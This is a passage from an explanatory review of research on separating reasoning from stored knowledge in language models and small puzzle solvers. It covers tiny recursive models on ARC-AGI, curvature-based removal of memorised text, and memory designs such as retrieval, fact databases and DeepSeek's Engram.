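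Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reduced this design to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with 7 million parameters and only two layers. It keeps track of the question x, its current answer y and a hidden state z, which serves as working notes. One round of revision consists of the updates

$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\ \text{(six times)},\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,z)\ \text{(once)},$$

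where f is the network. Three such rounds make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. An answer can therefore involve 336 passes through the same two layers.

TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while a network with 27 million parameters that predicted answers directly scored 21% and 0%. Adding layers to TRM lowered its score on very hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 87.4% with two layers and 79.5% with four, using about the same amount of computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise too much of a small training set, but admits having no theory of why revision works so well.

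The Sudoku result is a good example of learning from little data, since the network trained on 1,000 puzzles and was tested on 423,000 others. But each kind of puzzle needed its own training run, and the version that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test, while a different version solved 85.3% of them.

### How much practice the small networks need

In HRM and TRM, each puzzle has a label, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and the network learns which transformation goes with which label. The network doesn't receive a puzzle's examples as input when it solves the puzzle, so the developers have to include the test puzzles' examples in the training data, though not the answers. ARC Prize points out that HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on.

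TRM's 7 million parameters don't include these labels. For ARC-AGI-1, it was trained on 960 puzzles and about 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted versions of each, and every version had its own label of 512 numbers. The labels add roughly 490 million trained numbers. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde argues that calling this a 7-million-parameter model is misleading because the labels make it more like a lookup table.

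mvakde's own model is a small transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after 90 minutes of training on a gaming graphics card. It has no revision loop, so a small network doesn't need one to match TRM. It does need a good way of representing the puzzles. The ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 24% without the labels, and also when the model received the position of each cell along a single line instead of in three dimensions.

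HRM and TRM both practise on many puzzles of the same kind, although Chollet and colleagues describe them as doing without pretraining. To find out how much this practice helps, ARC Prize retrained HRM on the 400 evaluation puzzles without the 560 others, and its score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that training on some puzzles helps the model little with others, but this test still trained one network on all 400 puzzles together. When mvakde trained a separate network on each puzzle, the score dropped from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. For that model, at least, more than half of the score depended on practice with other puzzles.

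TRM also seems to depend on prior training. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) found that training only at test time especially hurt TRM's performance, while another small model remained competitive. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) estimated that TRM's usual training takes about 750,000 steps, but the ARC competition's time limit allowed only about 15,000. He therefore proposed training the model on public puzzles beforehand and then adapting it to the hidden ones.

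Practice on similar puzzles isn't enough by itself either. A 50-million-parameter transformer in *arc tiny transformer models* solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after its initial training. It reached 47.75% when it trained further at test time and chose among answers to 128 altered versions of each puzzle. Part of the gain came from having two guesses instead of one, but the network probably learned a lot from the new examples.

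### Newer solvers and their limits

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a simpler successor to these networks, the Simple Recursive Model, which updates a single state instead of keeping a separate answer and hidden state. The small model that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard is larger than TRM, but Faisal gives its size as 76 million parameters, far fewer than any leading language model has. Its developers trained it from scratch, starting with random parameters, but that training may still have been extensive.

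*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, repeatedly modifying the most promising candidates. Hand-written detectors for basic concepts guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the winning system from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

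People can also see how AlexNot reaches its answers by reading the programs it finds. But its designers supplied the concepts in advance, so AlexNot is not evidence of reasoning without prior knowledge. This doesn't disqualify the result, because the concepts roughly match the core knowledge that people bring to the puzzles.

None of these systems has been shown to reason across domains. The closest is a variant of AlexNot that recovers differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. Case and Danger used the same principles, but built the variant specifically for this second type of problem. A language model can move between puzzles, law and chemistry without being redesigned, and no small solver comes close to that. The evidence from small solvers therefore doesn't settle whether broad reasoning needs broad knowledge.

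### Removing memorised text from a language model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied a system with broader abilities, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. They removed parts of the model to try to erase memorised text without having to list everything it had memorised.

Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its parameters move away from their trained values. For a single memorised passage, the error rises sharply when the parameters move in certain directions. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so each one looks almost flat when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that matter for many passages remain curved on average. Low average curvature therefore suggests that a part of the model serves only a few passages.

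Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W they examined, they recorded the inputs a and the gradients g, which describe how the error would respond to changes in the matrix's outputs. They then approximated the curvature as

$$F_W\approx \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}].$$

Each of the two averages has a set of main directions, called eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue that measures the strength of each direction. If u_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues for the gradients, and v_j and μ_j are those for the inputs, the matrix splits into components:

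$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of component }(i,j)=\lambda_i\mu_j.$$

The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the fewest top components needed to reach 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the eigenvalues were 9 and 1 on both sides, the four components would have curvatures of 81, 9, 9 and 1. The first makes up 81% of the total, so the edit would remove the other three. They tried various layers to see which edits best suppressed memorised passages, then edited two matrices in each of three of the 32 layers.

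Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards, it completed 3.4% of passages from its training data and 16.1% of famous quotations. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
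| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recall of rare facts fell more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn frequent facts more reliably, and suggests the model stores rare facts in components with few other uses.

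The damage to arithmetic is more surprising, because adding numbers seems closer to reasoning than to recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms it uses for little else. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, since either would produce components with low average curvature.

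The result for logic is weaker than it looks in the table. On a test with two possible answers, a model that falls from 60% accuracy to guessing still keeps 83% of its original accuracy, and a model that was already guessing keeps all of it. Merullo and colleagues also give an example of reasoning that the edit supposedly improved, where the model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The edited model correctly answered False, but only because two errors cancelled out. It grouped the terms wrongly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as True.

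The edited model also kept at least 74% of its accuracy on questions answered from memory, so most of its stored knowledge remained. The experiment therefore shows that an edit can damage recall more than logic, but it doesn't show that a language model could reason with its facts removed.

### A difference of degree

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found evidence that language models do not keep facts in a single store, separate from reasoning, where deleting a fact would remove it from every task. Models often learned to use a fact in one task without being able to use it in another, and different sets of parameters supported different tasks that involved the same fact. An edited model that fails a quiz on a fact may therefore still be able to use that fact in other tasks.

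Elhelo and colleagues also found that a chain of thought helps partly because it engages parameters tied to other tasks. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to better reasoning may therefore come from better access to stored facts, which makes it difficult to measure the two separately.

*Digital Metabolism* (2026) proposes making a model unlearn facts until only a "logic core" is left, but acknowledges that facts and reasoning share the same weights. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) avoids this difficulty by keeping many facts out of the training text. Software replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders, so a sentence about Dante's birth in Florence becomes one about some person's birth in some place. The model can still learn that people have birthplaces and how to draw conclusions from a text. Comparing it with an ordinary model trained on the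 same text with the names left in would be a fairer test than editing, because nothing would have to be removed from shared weights.

The evidence so far supports only a partial separation of reasoning from stored knowledge. Facts about particular people and places are the easiest to separate. The small solvers have none, and Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged recall of rare facts far more than logic. Procedures are much harder to separate. The same edit damaged arithmetic even more than factual recall, and the small solvers all got their procedures from practice or from their designers.

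Probably no system could reason without some prior assumptions. A puzzle's examples can fit more than one rule, and the grids don't determine which is right. CompressARC favors the rule that gives the shorter description, but that length depends on the operations Liao and Gu built into the network.

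## Designs that store knowledge apart from reasoning

When Merullo and colleagues removed memorised text from a trained model, they also damaged its arithmetic. Other researchers try to avoid this problem by keeping facts out of a model's reasoning parts from the start.

The best-known name for this aim, the "cognitive core", comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was on OpenAI's founding team. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that pretraining does two unrelated things. The model gains knowledge, and it develops general methods, such as learning from examples in a prompt. Karpathy wants to keep the methods, which he calls the cognitive core, and remove most of the knowledge, so that the model has to look facts up.

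Chollet and colleagues also want knowledge and reasoning separated, but they don't propose a method. Karpathy suspects that stored knowledge gets in the way of reasoning. A model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training, which no person could do. He thinks people's poor memory forces them to find general patterns, whereas models rely on what they have memorized and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

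Karpathy guesses that a good core might need only about a billion parameters, though he was describing what might exist in 20 years. He thinks today's models are so large mainly because web text is of poor quality and most of their capacity goes into memorising it. But he would leave some basic knowledge in the core, because a model that looked everything up couldn't reason internally.

### Looking facts up as text

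The most common design, retrieval-augmented generation, adds a search system to an ordinary model. Software splits documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the prompt. The model's parameters still contain everything it memorised in pretraining, so this design supplements stored knowledge without separating it from reasoning.

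Text in the prompt is also easier for a model to use than knowledge in its parameters. Karpathy compares knowledge in the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. Patel quantified the difference for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Its parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per token of training text, but it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per prompt token, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than useful information, but they suggest why a model answers questions about a book better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt.

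In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from memorising facts during pretraining. They used a language model to find facts about people, places and other entities in Wikipedia, and stored 54.6 million of them in a database. Each entry links an entity and a relation to a value, as in (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. In the training text, they inserted a database query before each value. The model learned to predict the query and the surrounding words, but its errors on the value didn't count, so training did not push it to memorise "Ajaccio". When the finished model writes a query, software finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

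The table compares three models. Two have 382 million parameters, one ordinary and one trained with the database. The third is Llama 2, an off-the-shelf model about 18 times larger. The first test measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. The second measures how often a model completes a statement with the right fact.

| | Biographies | Completed statements |
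|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The database therefore supplied many of the facts. But the model still completed 38.5% of the statements without it, so it either had memorised some facts or could predict them from the wording.

On five tests of language understanding, the model with the database did about as well as the ordinary one. Moving facts out didn't bring the improvement that Karpathy's argument might lead one to expect. This is only weak evidence against him, because models this small can hardly reason. Zhao and colleagues describe more complex reasoning as an open challenge for their design.

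Zhao and colleagues also compared the database with document retrieval, using GPT-2 models with 355 million parameters. The database did better on biographies (23.9% to 20.1%), while retrieval did much better at completing statements (75.8% to 58.7%). The comparison is rough because the retrieval system seems to have used OpenAI's original GPT-2 rather than a model trained on the same text. Still, whole passages contain information that doesn't fit into triples, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval suits questions that combine several pieces of information.

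A later paper from the group, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes the queries more flexible by having the model send the database a list of numbers instead of naming an entity and a relation. A version with 360 million parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions, and predicted text better than models trained on 40 times as much data. Both results suggest that a small model can have access to a lot of knowledge, but neither measures how well it reasons.

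### Memory inside the network

Another approach stores knowledge as parameters but uses only a small part of them at a time. In 2025, researchers at Apple paired small language models with large banks of extra parameters arranged in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones. For each prompt, the system fetches the blocks of parameters that match the prompt's topic and adds them to the model. The design is meant to keep common knowledge and general reasoning in the small model and rare facts in the bank. A model with 160 million parameters, plus 18 million fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size.

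DeepSeek's Engram looks up stored memory for every token. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary models waste work recognising fixed phrases. For example, a model identifies "Diana, Princess of Wales" by gradually combining the words over about six layers, although a table could supply the same information in one step.

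Engram looks up the last two and three tokens at each position. A formula called a hash turns each short phrase into row numbers in large tables, and each row contains a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The same phrase always leads to the same rows, even where it means something different, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. The model therefore calculates a gate, which controls how much of the fetched information to use:

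$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here h̄ represents the context so far, k̄ represents the fetched information, and d is the length of both lists. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the fetched information doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the information has little effect. In examples the researchers examined, the gate opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way".

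Engram was tested against a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The Engram model had a table of 5.7 billion parameters in place of some of the experts.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain (points) |
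|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese poetry matching (CCPM) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 7.5 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
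| Facts about particular entities (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| Common-sense reasoning (WinoGrande) | 67.6 | 67.8 | 0.2 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the gains were larger in reasoning than in knowledge, which is true when BBH is compared with the two tests of plain factual recall. But the largest gain was on matching lines of classical poetry to descriptions, which depends heavily on familiar phrases, and a test of common-sense reasoning hardly improved. Some of the gains were also small. The three-point gain in programming amounts to five more problems out of 164, and a model with a table three times as large solved only one more problem than the model without Engram.

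It is surprising that a table of short phrases improves performance on reasoning problems. The researchers suggest that the table frees the early layers for other work. The fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the other model, as if the network had become deeper. If this is right, the model reasoned better because it had more layers left for reasoning, not because it knew less or relied less on memory, as Karpathy's argument would suggest. The two models trained on exactly the same text, so how well a model reasons depends on its design as well as on what its corpus covers.

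A table can't do the reasoning itself. Smaller models did best when the table got 20–25% of the parameters split between the two components. With about 60% in the table, the model was no better than one without a table, and larger shares made it worse.

To find out what the table contributed, Cheng and colleagues switched it off in the trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. But the rest of the model had learned to rely on the table to recognise names, so without it the model may have failed to identify the person in a question even if the answer was stored elsewhere. In reading comprehension, it could often find the answer in the passage. The researchers did not focus on tests that mix several abilities, because switching off the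 table makes those results unreliable. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how well the model can reason without its stored knowledge.

Lookup memory can also interfere with reasoning. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added it to two Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. With the memory, Qwen3-8B put 43% of laboratory procedures in the right order, up from 39%. But in fine-tuned versions of the model, adding the memory lowered accuracy on questions about such procedures from 60% to 39%. They therefore built a router that turns the memory on or off and adjusts its strength based on the question. The router avoided the worst losses, though the overall gains were modest.

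### Changing the order of training

In 2025, Seungwook Han and colleagues argued that next-token prediction ties reasoning to knowledge because a model learns both from the same human text. They proposed using reinforcement learning from the start, training the model to reason on made-up tasks that gradually get harder. Developers could then connect the model to a separate store of knowledge. The model would work from a short stretch of text at a time, which gives it fewer accidental patterns to rely on.

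One precedent is AlphaZero, which learned to play Go from the rules alone and surpassed AlphaGo, whose first version had studied human games. But Go gives a clear result after every game, and a random player can beat another random player. An untrained language model almost never produces a correct solution by chance, so training would have nothing to reinforce. Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on agents that learned to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking. They almost never earned a reward, and he concluded that a system needs pretraining first. His agents did not work up from easier tasks, though, so a good enough curriculum might help.

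It is also unclear whether the reasoning would transfer to other subjects, since the Tiny Recursive Model needed separate training for each kind of puzzle. Han and colleagues' proposal depends on made-up tasks producing skills that also work in law or chemistry, and nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a large scale.

A less radical approach, called procedural pretraining, uses ordinary next-token prediction but starts with abstract data, such as sequences of balanced brackets, before moving on to normal text. To predict a closing bracket, a model must track which brackets are still open, and the mechanism it learns for this may also help it follow references in a text. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues found that starting with even a small amount of such data let models reach the same prediction error with less text. So a model can learn some useful procedures without any facts. But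 it then learns facts and more procedures from the same text, so the finished model still mixes them.

If a model learned to reason first, it would still need a way to acquire specialised knowledge later. According to Yang, models learn very inefficiently from small collections of documents because they may need to see a fact in many forms before they can use it. To address this, he has a language model pick out the people, places and ideas in the documents and write new passages about how they relate. Training on these passages lets a model learn more from the same sources.

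This is a little like how Karpathy thinks people read. He sees a book as a set of prompts for thinking about its contents and discussing them with others. He warns that a model asked to reflect on the same chapter ten times will write nearly the same thing each time, and that training on too much of such text makes the model worse. Yang's method gets more variety by asking about different combinations of topics. However, it stores the new knowledge in the same parameters as everything else, so it makes knowledge easier to add but no easier to separate from reasoning.

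### Objections to a clean split

A system has to know something about a subject to look up the right fact. To query Zhao and colleagues' database, a model has to name both an entity and a relation. In harder problems, working out what to look up can take most of the effort. For example, OpenAI's model solved the Thompson's group F problem with a theorem from 1983. A model without that theorem in its parameters would have had to search for such a result without knowing it existed.

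One reply is that newer designs don't need a precise question. Feldman and colleagues' model can search by approximate meaning, and Engram looks up every phrase automatically. A fast, cheap model could also run thousands of searches and read the results. Karpathy would leave a basic education in the core. That is sensible, but it makes the separation only partial, and nobody knows how much education a core would need to search well in an advanced field.

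Another objection is that reasoning skill may consist largely of compressed experience. Chess masters recognize familiar groups of pieces at a glance, and would presumably play much worse if they had to look up each group. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke points out that people learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after much practice. If a model's techniques depend on its memory of examples, removing the examples could remove the techniques. Goedecke adds that larger models seem to have broader concepts. A small model may represent only "dog" where a large one also represents "animal" and "pet", so a small core might lack the concepts needed for good reasoning.

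The first part of this objection is stronger for procedures than for facts. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned shortcuts from strings of meaningless letters, so a system can compress experience without knowing anything about the world. But the model needed a lot of practice, and what it learned from that practice would have to stay in the core. As for size, small models have improved quickly. Goedecke notes that a model about 58 times smaller than GPT-3 scores around 65% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 44%. Because many MMLU questions test knowledge, this also shows that developers have learned to fit more knowledge into small models, and it doesn't show that small models reason well without that knowledge.

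Facts may also combine differently depending on where a model stores them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required following a link to another person and then finding a birth year. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were only starting to show this ability. They failed even on short inputs with no distracting text, so the difficulty was in following the link. That is a problem for the idea of a core with a billion parameters, but these models had received only general pretraining. A smaller model might learn the skill through later training on reasoning or by imitating a larger model.

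Writing out the steps can help a model combine facts from a separate memory. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed facts in a model by editing only its lookup memory, then asked questions that depended on several facts in a row. When the model answered directly, it did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. With a chain of thought, it was nearly three times as accurate as with the best competing method. The researchers explain that each intermediate name the model writes can trigger the lookup for the next fact.

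Models may also combine retrieved facts more easily than memorised ones, since Han and McClelland's models generalised better from sentences in the prompt than after fine-tuning. But a model may still fail to draw an inference after looking up the facts it needs.

### What a working separation would change

The most immediate benefit would be lower cost. A model that could run on a phone would be almost free to use, and Goedecke argues that processing stored facts about the kings of England is wasteful when a user asks about an email. Engram already reduces the cost of storage. The phrases in a text determine which rows the model needs, so software can fetch those rows in advance from cheaper memory. Cheng and colleagues added a 100-billion-parameter table this way, and the model ran at most 2.8% slower. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes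 a shared pool of memory outside the graphics chips to cut hardware costs further.

So far, however, storing knowledge in a lookup table has not made the rest of the model small. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists Engram as part of that model's design. According to Unsloth's guide to running the model, also titled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, Engram's lookup table has 196 billion parameters and can stay on a disk, but the rest of the model has 552 billion. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, reported that the model outperformed DeepSeek's earlier V4 Pro except in how much it knows. Reasoning can therefore improve without a matching increase in knowledge. Engram may not be the reason, because DeepSeek also changed the model's architecture and training data and used more reinforcement learning.

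Goedecke also doubts that people would choose a small core if larger models remained better. When GPT-3.5 was new, many people thought having it on a phone would be transformative. Today's small models are stronger than GPT-3.5, but most users still prefer the best large ones.

Separate storage would also make facts easier to correct and delete. When Zhao and colleagues deleted database entries about invented authors, the model behaved much like one that had never had those facts, with no loss of general ability. The best competing method, which retrains the model, caused some loss. But deleting an entry doesn't remove anything the model itself has memorised, so a company that had to erase someone's personal information would still have to check the model for it.

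Lookup memory is harder to edit because it stores phrases rather than facts, and people can express the same fact in many ways. To change a fact, Cai and colleagues have the model rephrase it several times. They then work out what the memory should contribute in each case and adjust all the relevant entries together, making smaller changes to common phrases because many unrelated sentences use them. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of rephrased ones. The best competing method reached 67.1% on the rephrased questions. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests. The researchers warn that people could use the same method to insert false information.

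Chollet and colleagues connect the mixing of knowledge and reasoning to "jagged intelligence", Karpathy's term for models excelling at some tasks and failing at others that look easier. A reasoning core that worked equally well with any facts would perform more evenly across tasks. To automate a new field, a developer could give the core that field's literature and avoid much of the expensive work of collecting training data, but would still need a way to check answers. Bi and colleagues' results also suggest that adding knowledge wouldn't help equally everywhere.

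Benchmark scores would be easier to interpret too, although Chollet and colleagues expect to need new benchmarks to show when researchers have separated knowledge from reasoning. If the store were fully separate, a tester could delete everything about a subject, repeat the test and measure how much of the score depended on that knowledge. But the existing designs move mainly facts and familiar phrases out of the core. Whatever a model learned from practicing on thousands of similar puzzles would still be in the core, where the tester couldn't delete it.
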